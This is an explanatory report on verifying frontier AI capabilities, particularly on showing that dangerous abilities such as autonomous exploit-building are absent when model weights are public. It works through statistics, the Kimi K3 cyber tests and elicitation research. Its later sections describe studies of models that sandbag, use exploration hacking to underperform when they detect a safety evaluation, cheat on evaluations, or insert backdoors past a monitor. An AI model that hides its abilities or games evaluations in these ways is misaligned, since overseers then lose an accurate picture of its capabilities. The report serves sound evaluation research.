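# Verifying Frontier AI Capabilities When the Components Are Public: Characterising Capability and Confirming Absence

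## What is being verified, and what "publicly available components" means

Capability verification means establishing, with evidence that others can check, what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can and cannot do. In engineering, verifying a system means showing that it meets its specification, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word in the same way. For a dangerous capability, the specification is usually that the system cannot do something, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon or break into a defended computer network without human help.

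A negative claim of that kind is easiest to discuss when one company owns the system and runs it on its own servers. But some developers publish the trained model at the core of a very capable system for anyone to download, and other people publish software and techniques that make such a model more useful. During 2026, the ability to build working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) without human help spread from one restricted model to public ones. Anyone who claims that AI cannot do something therefore has to specify which AI system they mean, who is using it, and what components it is built from.

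### Terms

A *model* is a computer program, usually one that has learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, which hold what the model has learned. A *system* is one or more models plus the other parts that make them usable, such as a chat window or a content filter. These definitions follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The *harness*, which many writers call a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. How capable a system is depends on the model, but also on the harness and the person using it.

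A *capability* is what a system can achieve across a family of tasks when someone tries to get the best out of it. The definition covers a family of tasks because a single solved problem is weak evidence, since the model may have seen the answer in training. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the notation f|_A ≈ g for "model f has capability g over domain A", meaning that f behaves roughly like g on the inputs in A. A is a set of inputs, and g is the function we want the model to compute, such as one that maps a faulty program to its corrected version. Writing a claim this way requires stating A, which is useful because people who disagree about whether a model "can program" often have different programs in mind.

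*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account that also refers to trying: a machine-learning system has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This account distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion. It is hard to say what trying means for a program, and in questions of misuse the effort that matters is mostly the user's. "Reliably" is also too strict for some purposes. An attacker who can retry easily, and can tell at once when an attempt has worked, may be satisfied with a system that usually fails. *Foundational Challenges* allows for this by distinguishing claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present or robustly present.

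*Elicitation* means trying to draw out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, further training or more computing power. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists techniques such as giving the model a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute (the computing power used to train the model). A score from a single plain prompt can therefore be far lower than what a user who applies these techniques could get from the same weights.

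*Frontier-class* means at or near the level of the strongest systems known at a stated date, in a stated domain. The usual definitions omit the date. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) describes frontier models as those with cutting-edge capabilities, but a model that fits this description now will eventually stop fitting it. The domain matters because capabilities are "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it. Leading systems do well at some very hard tasks and fail at easier ones, so a system can be frontier-class in mathematics and far below that level in laboratory biology.

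### Three questions

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, sort the parties concerned with open-weight AI into those who build it, those who assess it, and those who make and enforce the rules. All of them ask what AI can do, but they may mean any of these:

- What can this system do?
- Does this system lack a given capability?
- Does anyone, anywhere, have a system with that capability?

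The answer to "what can this system do?" is a *characterisation*, a measured description of what the system does under stated conditions. Developers want one to compare a new model with the last, and customers want one before they buy. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces January 2026 draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. If the tests miss something the system could have done, these readers lose little more than some of the value they could have got from it.

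In the weeks before a release, a developer needs to know whether its system lacks certain dangerous capabilities. Several companies have published safety frameworks that name in advance capabilities that would carry intolerable risk without safeguards, such as substantially helping people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, a developer that can show the capability is missing may release the model without special safeguards, and one that cannot show it adds safeguards or tests further. Evaluators inside or outside the company supply the evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop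 biological weapons.

A negative answer here is an *absence claim*. It covers much more than a characterisation does, because it applies to every way of running the system, including ways the test team did not think of. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same survey, calls it particularly challenging to ensure that a capability is absent, because what a system can do in practice depends on its user's skill.

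Governments have the most reason to ask whether anyone has such a system. The answer affects whether hospitals, banks and power companies should strengthen their defences now, and whether restricting one company's model would gain any time. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute argues that state-backed evaluators can use national-security information in their tests, and that repeated evaluations let governments revise their response. Developers ask a related question when they assess *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) holds that a public model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That reasoning is sound only if somebody has checked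 what is available elsewhere.

A positive finding carries over from one question to the next. If a test shows that a system can do X, then the system does not lack X, and at least one party in the world has it. Negative findings do not carry over. A company may test its own model thoroughly, find it weak, and have learned nothing about a rival's model or about what a stranger has built from downloaded parts. (How far repeated failures support a negative even about one system is a statistical problem of its own.)

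### How a capability evaluation runs

Evaluators and specialists in the field first describe how serious harm might come about, for instance through an intrusion into a company's network, and identify the bottleneck, the step that now stops most people who would attempt it. They then decide what to measure and choose a proxy task, a safe stand-in for that step. In computer security this is often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the solver must find information hidden in a practice system. The AI Security Institute finds that experiments with people doing real scientific tasks are easy to interpret but slow and expensive, while automated question sets are quick to run but harder to interpret. To elicit the capability, evaluators give the model whatever prompts, tools and extra attempts a realistic adversary would use. A program or a person scores the output, ideally against a human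 baseline that shows whether a result of 10 per cent is good or bad. Someone also has to read the records of the runs, because NIST and other evaluators have found that AI agents (models that act through tools over many steps) can use those tools to cheat. The weakest step is inferring danger from the score. A low score supports the conclusion that the bottleneck still holds, but only if experts chose the right bottleneck, the proxy resembles it, and the elicitation was good enough. Even for the most realistic simulations, the Frontier Model Forum sees no established consensus on how to turn results into an estimate of real-world risk.

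The Forum also suggests giving results a limited period of validity, because a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools released next year. Most of these tests evaluate one model at a time, so they can miss what an adversary would gain by combining two models with complementary strengths. Both problems arise because the tests cover only one component of a system, and other people control the rest.

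### The components

A *component* is a part from which someone assembles a working AI system. The table gives the position for each main kind.

| Component | Who can obtain it now | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone, for open-weight models; for closed models, only the owner | No, after publication |
| Harness | Anyone, where the code is open; customers, where a company hosts it | Copies of open code stay; a company can shut a hosted service |
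| Tools | Anyone, for ordinary software; account holders, for online services | Installed software stays; a service can refuse a user |
| Training data | Anyone, for public datasets; users of a stronger model can also collect its outputs | No, though a model's owner can cut off further outputs |
| Published methods | Any reader | No |
| Rented computing | Anyone who can pay and whom a provider accepts | Yes, by closing the account |

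An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Most such models are not fully open source, because the developer keeps back the training data and code. Özcan and colleagues argue that the weights are still the most important component for governance, because they result from a very expensive training process and whoever holds them can retrain the model for new purposes. In July 2025 Hugging Face, the main public repository, hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, though most were far below frontier class.

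Deletion and licensing are weak ways to regain control of released weights. Repositories can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Licences can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence. Closed weights could also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

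Harnesses and methods are public partly because evaluators need them. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison of harnesses, lists the AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, as open-source software, and the Institute has also published its checklist for good elicitation. Software and advice that help a tester get more out of a model will help other users do the same. A less obvious source of training data is *distillation*, in which a weaker "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher's owner can refuse further requests but cannot retrieve the answers users have already saved.

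Computing power is the component that suppliers control most, and for the largest models it is a real obstacle. Tse and colleagues note that serving and retraining the biggest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise. They distinguish four kinds of user: ordinary users who run what they find, skilled developers with a single machine of the kind used for AI, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors comparable to a developer. The first two groups matter too, because a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards once and publish the altered version for ordinary users to download. The obstacle is also lower for running a model than for retraining it, and a buyer who owns the chips does not depend on a provider to rent them.

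### Closed models and open-weight models

The owner of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through an application or a programming interface. Because every request passes through machines the owner controls, the owner can watch for misuse, bar a customer, test the deployed version again when a new elicitation technique appears, and withdraw the model if the result is bad. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version. It gave up that option when it later published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Users were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written,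 and OpenAI cannot reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies.

The developer of an open-weight model can still retest its own copy, but it cannot see who runs the others or how people have altered them, and users can switch off any filter that came with the download. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because an open model cannot be made closed again. They conclude that a developer should judge an open-weight model before release by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it, and that the decision to publish can come in stages. Their example is GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group of users, and only after further safety evaluation to public download. Staging delays the public release but does not make it reversible. The example also comes from an interested party, since the model's developer, Z.AI,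 co-wrote the framework.

In practice the contrast is less sharp. Owners of closed models see requests and answers but often not what people do with the answers, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers have used hosted retraining services to override safeguards. Independent researchers can often characterise an open-weight model more fully than a closed one, because they can examine the open model's internals, repeat the developer's tests and try attacks that a closed interface would block. But nobody can keep track of all the systems that people have built from an open-weight model.

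## Why one success shows presence and many failures do not show absence

Even for a single system with no altered copies to track, showing that a capability is present requires very different evidence from showing that it is absent.

### The logical form of the two claims

Let E stand for all the ways in which people could run a given system at a given date. One member of E is a particular combination of prompt, harness, tools and computing budget and, for an open-weight model, any retraining. Let S(e) mean that the system achieves the result in question when someone runs it in way e. Then:

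- Presence: ∃e ∈ E such that S(e). At least one way of running the system works.
- Absence: ∀e ∈ E, not S(e). Every way of running the system fails.

Absence is the negation of presence, so one e that works proves presence and refutes absence. If evaluators try forty ways and all forty fail, they have shown absence only over those forty. To extend the result to the rest of E, they must assume that nothing they left out works much better than what they tried, and most disputes about absence claims are about this assumption.

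Public components make the premise harder to uphold, because E grows whenever someone publishes a better harness. A larger E cannot overturn a finding of presence, since the method that worked is still available, but it can overturn a finding of absence even if the model has not changed. An absence claim about all public systems is even harder to establish, because it must hold for every system and every way of running each one.

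Since a capability covers a family of tasks, S(e) usually means that the system succeeds at some minimum rate. That rate can be very low for an attacker who can retry freely. A lower minimum makes presence easier to show and absence harder to show.

A success also has to be genuine, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. But evaluators can check a suspicious success by reading the record and repeating the run, whereas records of failed attempts don't cover the approaches that nobody tried.

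### How much zero successes can rule out

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials, each with the same unknown success rate p, and sees no successes. The probability of that outcome is (1 − p)^n. For large values of p it is tiny, so the data count strongly against them. The usual convention is to reject every p that would have produced n straight failures less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

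p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Unless n is very small, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 further tries, if the true rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 41 | 7% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
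| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

The bound shrinks slowly as the number of trials grows. To exclude success rates above 1 per cent, an evaluator needs 299 consecutive failures, and lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials. Even a 1 per cent success rate is not reassuring when retrying is easy, since the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

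Retries are often cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* estimates that one attempt at a long simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. A hundred attempts would cost about $4,600 with the first and $120 with the second. Whether failure has other consequences depends on the task. Someone who builds an exploit against software on their own machine can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing, but a failed intrusion into a live network may alert its defenders.

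The 95 per cent is not the probability that the true rate lies below the bound. Calculating that probability would also require an estimate of how likely the capability was before the test.

### Forty-one failures by Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI was about to release as open weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each of its 41 tasks, the model has to write a working exploit for a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs the code of web pages in the Chrome browser. The benchmark gives credit for partial progress. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, it grades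 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, which lets the attacker take control of the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but it achieved arbitrary code execution in 0 of 41 samples. The strongest models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average. The agencies updated their page on 12 August without saying what had changed, but its headline results match those reported in July in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

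The 41 failures show that Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the leaders under these conditions, because a model with their success rate would have about a one in a trillion chance of failing every time. They are much weaker evidence that Kimi K3 lacks the capability. With n = 41, the formula gives an upper bound of about 7 per cent on the model's true success rate, and an attacker with a 7 per cent rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The agencies' wording is consistent with this limit, since they report that the model failed to produce such exploits and do not claim that it is unable to.

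The 7 per cent bound applies only to the average success rate across these 41 tasks, and only if the runs are independent. The calculation uses the same success rate for every task, but the tasks are 41 different flaws, some surely harder than others. If p_i is the success rate on task i, the probability of 41 failures is the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). For a given average, that product is largest when all the p_i are equal. Unequal rates therefore make 41 failures less likely than equal rates would, so the bound on the average still holds.

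A model with an average that low could still be good at particular tasks. Suppose it could exploit three of the flaws 63 per cent of the time each and never exploit the other 38. One attempt at each task would produce no successes about 5 per cent of the time, which is just enough that a test at the 5 per cent level would not reject this possibility. For any single flaw, one failed attempt gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 95 per cent, which is almost no information. An attacker who needs one working exploit cares about the highest p_i, not the mean.

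The 41 flaws in the benchmark are recent and come from one browser engine. They are not a random sample of the flaws attackers might use, so the bound does not extend to flaws outside the benchmark. Attackers can choose older or less carefully written software, and the benchmark provides no estimate of how well Kimi K3 would do there.

The trials may not be independent either. If the harness lacks a tool that the model needs at the final step, all 41 runs fail for the same reason and amount to little more than one observation. If c is the probability that the set-up contains a fault that would make every run fail, then the probability of seeing no successes is at least c, no matter how capable the model is or how many trials are run. Once c exceeds 5 per cent, no number of failures can produce a 95 per cent bound, because more runs reduce only the error due to chance, not the error due to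 the set-up.

There are several reasons to think another set-up might have done better. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort at elicitation when comparing earlier open-weight models, and so probably underestimated them slightly. Other AISI work in 2026 found that a higher compute cap changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve, so a bound from one budget cannot be applied to a larger one. The joint assessment came out before Moonshot released the weights, and AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted at the time. Anyone can now retrain the model, and the assessment did not test these retrained versions, which also belong to E.

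How much retraining would help depends on why the model failed. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of a model from the American company Anthropic, whose filters block advanced offensive cyber requests. The Decoder suggests that, if the accusation is true, Kimi K3 may have picked up general programming skill from those outputs but few examples of exploit-building. This explanation is speculation based on an allegation. An outsider could fill a gap in the training data more easily than a shortage of underlying ability, but the 41 failures don't show which of the two was responsible.

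### An average can hide the best run

The same assessment contains a test with the opposite result. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, a simulated company network for practice attacks. It has about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps from initial access to data theft. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). On average it reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

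One of Kimi K3's ten attempts completed the whole 32-step chain, but a reader who saw only the average of step 17 would conclude that the model gets about halfway. If a completion counts as step 32, the other nine attempts averaged a little over step 15. Reaching step 17 also doesn't mean completing half of the work, because the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed.

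The completed run led the agencies to describe Kimi K3 as "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", given initial access and an instruction to attack. If the true completion rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts will include no completion 35 per cent of the time. The agencies would then have had an average of about 15 and no success to report, even though the model was the same.

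One success in ten attempts is weak evidence of reliability. The exact 95 per cent interval for the completion rate runs from 0.3 to 45 per cent, and two closed models that finished in six and seven attempts out of ten are more dependable. The result also applies only to the range, which had a deliberate route through it, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A real network might stop the same model early. The success therefore establishes that the model has the capability on the range, but extending that conclusion to real targets requires a further argument that the range resembles them.

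For anyone worried about misuse, the best run and the number of attempts behind it are more useful than the mean. AISI's charts of this range show each model's average as a line within a band from the worst of ten attempts to the best. The best of ten is only a lower bound on the best of a thousand.

### When finite tests can certify a capability

Both tests raise the general question of when finitely many trials can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) answer it mathematically in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*. They define a task as a distribution from which to draw test items and a judge that scores the model's output on each item, so a fixed model has a distribution of scores on every task. They define a capability as any summary that depends only on those score distributions across the family, such as the model's average error on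 each task or its worst average error on any task. The evaluator may choose questions freely, even adapting them to earlier answers, but cannot retrain the model or look inside it.

Their positive result applies when the capability is defined as the expected score on a stated distribution. Random sampling will then estimate it to within ε using on the order of 1/ε² samples. This holds for any model because the randomness comes from the evaluator's own sampling. The zero-success bound is a special case of the same reasoning.

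Matters are more complicated when the claim covers several environments, such as the networks of hospitals, banks and power companies. With m environments that have nothing in common, the evaluator needs on the order of m/ε² samples, which is no better than testing each one separately. When environments overlap, one set of samples can serve them all. The evaluator draws items from a common distribution q and then reweights each score according to how much more or less often the item would occur in a given environment than in q. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with a number V, the χ²-radius, which is the worst mismatch between q and any environment when the evaluator has chosen q as well as possible. They prove that a number of samples proportional to

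(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough, where δ is the permitted chance that any of the estimates is off by more than ε. With V held constant and δ at 5 per cent, going from 100 environments to 1,000 raises this requirement by about 30 per cent. For unrelated environments it rises tenfold.

The negative result concerns claims about every input, such as the claim that a model never makes a mistake in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues study small logical circuits that answer 0 or 1 to an input of n bits, where 1 marks an error, and ask whether an evaluator can count the errors to within M. The proof compares a circuit that has no errors with one whose errors fill a single block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, placed at random among the 2^n possible inputs. An evaluator who tests T inputs hits the block with a probability of at most T(2M + 1)/2^n. If that is no more than a quarter, then at least three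 times in four the evaluator sees only correct answers from both circuits and cannot tell them apart. Any count the evaluator then reports is wrong by more than M for at least one of the circuits.

With 40-bit inputs and a tolerance of 1,000, an evaluator could ask 137 million questions and still be unable to distinguish a perfect circuit from one with 2,001 errors. The faulty circuit can be simple, since it only checks whether the input lies between two numbers. The evaluator can therefore fail even when the number of questions far exceeds the length of a full description of the circuit.

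The same mathematics applies to dangerous capabilities if 1 marks a success at something harmful instead of an error. A model can fail on a long run of questions and still succeed on a small set of inputs that the testers never tried. Black-box testing (testing by questions and answers alone) therefore cannot, in general, support a test team's claim that its questions cover "everything the model might do".

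The theorem is a worst-case result, showing that for any method of testing there is some circuit that defeats it. It does not imply that tests for dangerous capabilities are worthless, and it gives no reason to think that trained language models keep their skills in tiny isolated blocks. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them. They also describe a class of functions, the parity functions, for which testing works very well. Any wrong function in this class errs on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random questions would miss it about once in a million times. Real skills probably lie somewhere between these cases. A model that can exploit one flaw can usually exploit similar ones, and this regularity lets evaluators draw conclusions from a sample about tasks outside it. The theorem does not establish how regular a given skill is, so evaluators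 have to find that out themselves.

The 2,001 bad inputs in the example are about two in every billion, so a criminal who guesses at random is as unlikely to find one as the evaluator was. The result is worrying if the user can search in a way the evaluator cannot, or if somebody planted the behaviour and knows how to trigger it.

Dangerous-capability testing is harder than the problem Wu and colleagues analyse in two respects. They assume that the evaluator knows the whole task family, whereas test teams have to guess what attackers will try. They also assume that the tested model stays fixed, but people can retrain an open-weight model after the test. However, an evaluator who holds the weights can retrain the model or examine its internals, and the impossibility result does not cover such evidence.

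### Whether an upper bound is possible at all

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability, never upper bounds. When a system completes a task, we know it can do at least that much. When it fails, we have no principled way to tell whether the test drew out the best it can do. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, it exploited 5 per cent of the test cases for one common type of memory flaw. Researchers on Project Naptime then ran the same model in a new harness, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Repeating the original test thousands of times would have given a very precise estimate of 5 per cent without revealing that the model could do better.

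They add that partial skill makes the problem worse, because a model that can do most of the components of a dangerous task might learn the missing one from material a user puts in its prompt. Kimi K3 fit that description on ExploitBench, where it made progress up the ladder on many flaws but reached the top on none.

Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception, for misuse of an existing model. Here the evaluator needs to know only the most that an attacker could get out of the model, not the most it could ever do. If the evaluators are better at eliciting capabilities than any attacker, their failure is good evidence that attackers will fail. The exception is plausible for a closed model when the attackers are amateurs and the testers have a version without safeguards that they can also retrain. It is least plausible for open weights, where, as Barnett and Thiergart note, attackers are in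 essentially the same position as the evaluators. It also does not help with a system that acts on its own account, which might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit, or might deliberately underperform when it recognises a test.

Some evaluators reply that this asks for too much. They agree that no test suite can prove that a system will remain unable to do something whatever techniques people invent later, but argue that a decision needs only a probability. On this view, evaluators should measure how performance rises with the money, labour and computing used for elicitation, then predict what ten or a hundred times the effort would achieve, with an allowance for better techniques over the next few years. The prediction is a range, for instance of what a determined group could get from the model with a million dollars in four years' time. If the top of the 95 per cent range crosses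 an agreed level of danger, the developer treats the model as dangerous. Evaluators can also check how often their past ranges were right.

The reply seems correct but incomplete. Barnett and Thiergart write that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a capability is missing. It could still be strong evidence when combined with a record of how much extra effort usually improves results. The two sides disagree about whether gains from elicitation are regular enough to forecast. Barnett and Thiergart themselves cite benchmarks on which the same model improved steadily as people refined the software around it, and a forecaster could extrapolate from a history like that. But a range fitted to gradual gains would probably have missed a jump from 5 to 71 per cent, and a range wide enough to include it would have classed a great many harmless models as dangerous.

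The forecast also has to cover a longer period for open weights. The developer cannot withdraw them, so the forecast has to hold for every harness and retraining method that people will apply to them for as long as the model is worth using. The developer may first learn that the forecast was wrong when someone else gets the model to show the capability.

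## How evaluators try to find the most a system can do

To forecast what outsiders could get a model to do, evaluators need to know how much they can get it to do themselves. The harness they choose affects both how many problems a model solves and which ones. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five harnesses around one model on 300 software faults, and the best harness missed 37 faults that at least one of the others solved.

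*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, concludes that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". Even when evaluators document their elicitation, a score can understate what the system can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that the evaluation group METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models it measured, and still treats its measurements as lower bounds. To treat a result as an upper bound, evaluators also need an argument that nobody who matters will get more out of the system than they did.

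### From a test score to a ceiling

Josh Clymer sets out the structure of that argument in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. He defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. It usually has four steps:

1. Specify a risk metric. This may be a yes-or-no outcome or a quantity, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
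2. Construct a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the highest performance the model might reach on the proxy task.
4. Extrapolate from that performance to a bound on the risk metric.

In the study Clymer uses as an example, researchers wanted to know how many backdoors an untrusted model might insert over a whole deployment. They wrote programming problems in which the model tried to insert backdoors while a monitor watched for them. A red team, people who play the attacker, prompted the model to carry out the most promising attacks. The researchers then used statistics and game theory to make a conservative estimate for real use.

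These steps are close to those of an ordinary evaluation, but the third is harder because it has to draw out at least as much from the model as anyone or anything will in deployment. People might get more out of the model than the testers did, by building a better harness or retraining it. Clymer calls elicitation that guards against this *human-bounding*. Real inputs might also bring out behaviour that the test inputs did not, and elicitation that guards against this is called *generalisation-bounding*.

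In both kinds, the evaluators replace the people or the model they do not trust with a *bounding adversary*, a test team or test model at least as dangerous as the original. If the bounding adversary cannot cause the harm, the original should not be able to either.

### Whom a red team can stand in for

Evaluators can check whether a red team is an adequate substitute for human attackers by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who would try to misuse the model, and each contractor would likely be more skilled. New research does not invalidate the comparison as long as the red team keeps working, because it can read whatever the terrorists can.

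The same 100 contractors cannot stand in for the whole research community working on open models. They have less labour and less varied skill, and they would have to match methods that nobody has invented yet. Even unskilled attackers can benefit from those methods, because they can download what researchers publish. A red team may outperform any lone attacker on the day of the test but do worse than one who has the following year's tools.

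Clymer therefore limits the method to *stationary* deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed. He allows a developer to treat a changing deployment as a series of stationary ones and repeat the test for each, but only if the software stays secure on the developer's servers, so that the developer can respond if the system's maximum capability rises. Open weights do not meet this condition because nobody can recall the copies.

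### When a model may underperform on the test

A model *sandbags* when it conceals what it can do during an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways this could arise. A capable model might do it strategically, a malicious developer might train a model to fool evaluators, or a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might only hide it. A model may also score low for more ordinary reasons. It may still be averse to harmful tasks after training meant to make it comply, or it may imitate how a person would approach a task when another approach would suit it better.

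Evaluators have two main ways to deal with underperformance. One is to prompt a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to comply with every request. Clymer argues that to rely on its score, evaluators must list the plausible causes of underperformance, show that helpful-only training removes most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. A general aversion to harm would probably appear during that training, which could then remove it, but sandbagging on a few strategically important tasks might never appear.

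The other way is to train the model on the dangerous task. The evaluators must then argue that a model that underperforms on the test would also have underperformed during training, and that training would have corrected the underperformance.

Clymer thinks a sandbagging model faces a dilemma. If it underperforms on a few tasks, the low scores stand out against its other results. If it underperforms on many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behaviour, because the developer's engineers are trying to improve the model at those tasks. The dilemma is weaker when nobody knows what score to expect, which is often true of new and dangerous tasks.

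### Testing elicitation on models with known hidden abilities

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose real ability they already know. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password, using the score with the password as the maximum they could hope to reach.

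On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often recovered performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Quality mattered more than quantity. When a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, performance often stayed well below the model's full level, however many the researchers used. For a dangerous task, evaluators may have no expert demonstrations at all.

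If evaluators can recognise a good answer but cannot write one, they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces the ones that score well. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance this way, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever solved a problem. Training has nothing to reinforce until an attempt succeeds, so, as in testing for rare successes, evaluators may need a very large number of attempts. One of their methods sampled 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, the chance of even one success in 32,000 is about 27 per cent.

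In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform by exploiting this. The models learned to avoid high-scoring attempts, so that reinforcement learning would not find them. One model passed about 65 per cent of tests on a programming benchmark, but only about 20 per cent when the task carried a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning left the lower score almost flat, although it succeeded on a version trained less thoroughly to underperform. An evaluator who saw only the flat curve could easily conclude that the model lacked the ability.

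Supervised training on good demonstrations restored the model's performance within about 100 steps, because this training does not depend on what the model tries. A second AI model that read the outputs could also tell these models from really weak ones. Jang and colleagues had to train the models to hold back their exploration, but some frontier models without such training reasoned explicitly about doing so once they had enough information about how they were being trained. They were limited less by their ability to reason this way than by their tendency to act on it.

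*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared elicitation techniques and, according to Jang and colleagues, found that retraining was generally the most effective. A later experiment on that project's test models had less clear-cut results. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on models with two kinds of lock, passwords and a training method called circuit-breaking. The table shows accuracy after elicitation for a base model and for a version trained to follow instructions.

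| Method | Password, base | Password, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Retraining the whole model | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Retraining selected internal parts | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

No method was best on all four models. An evaluator who relied on worked examples would have badly underestimated the circuit-broken base model, and one who relied on full retraining would have underestimated both password-locked models. The last row shows Niyigaba and colleagues' method, which adjusts the parts of the model whose connections change most when the model underperforms.

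Results also varied from run to run. The password-locked base model scored an average of 28 per cent over five runs of full retraining, with a reported spread of 17 points either way, so a team that trained it only once could have got a misleadingly low score. The best result across several methods and runs is a more useful estimate of the most a system can do than the average of any one method.

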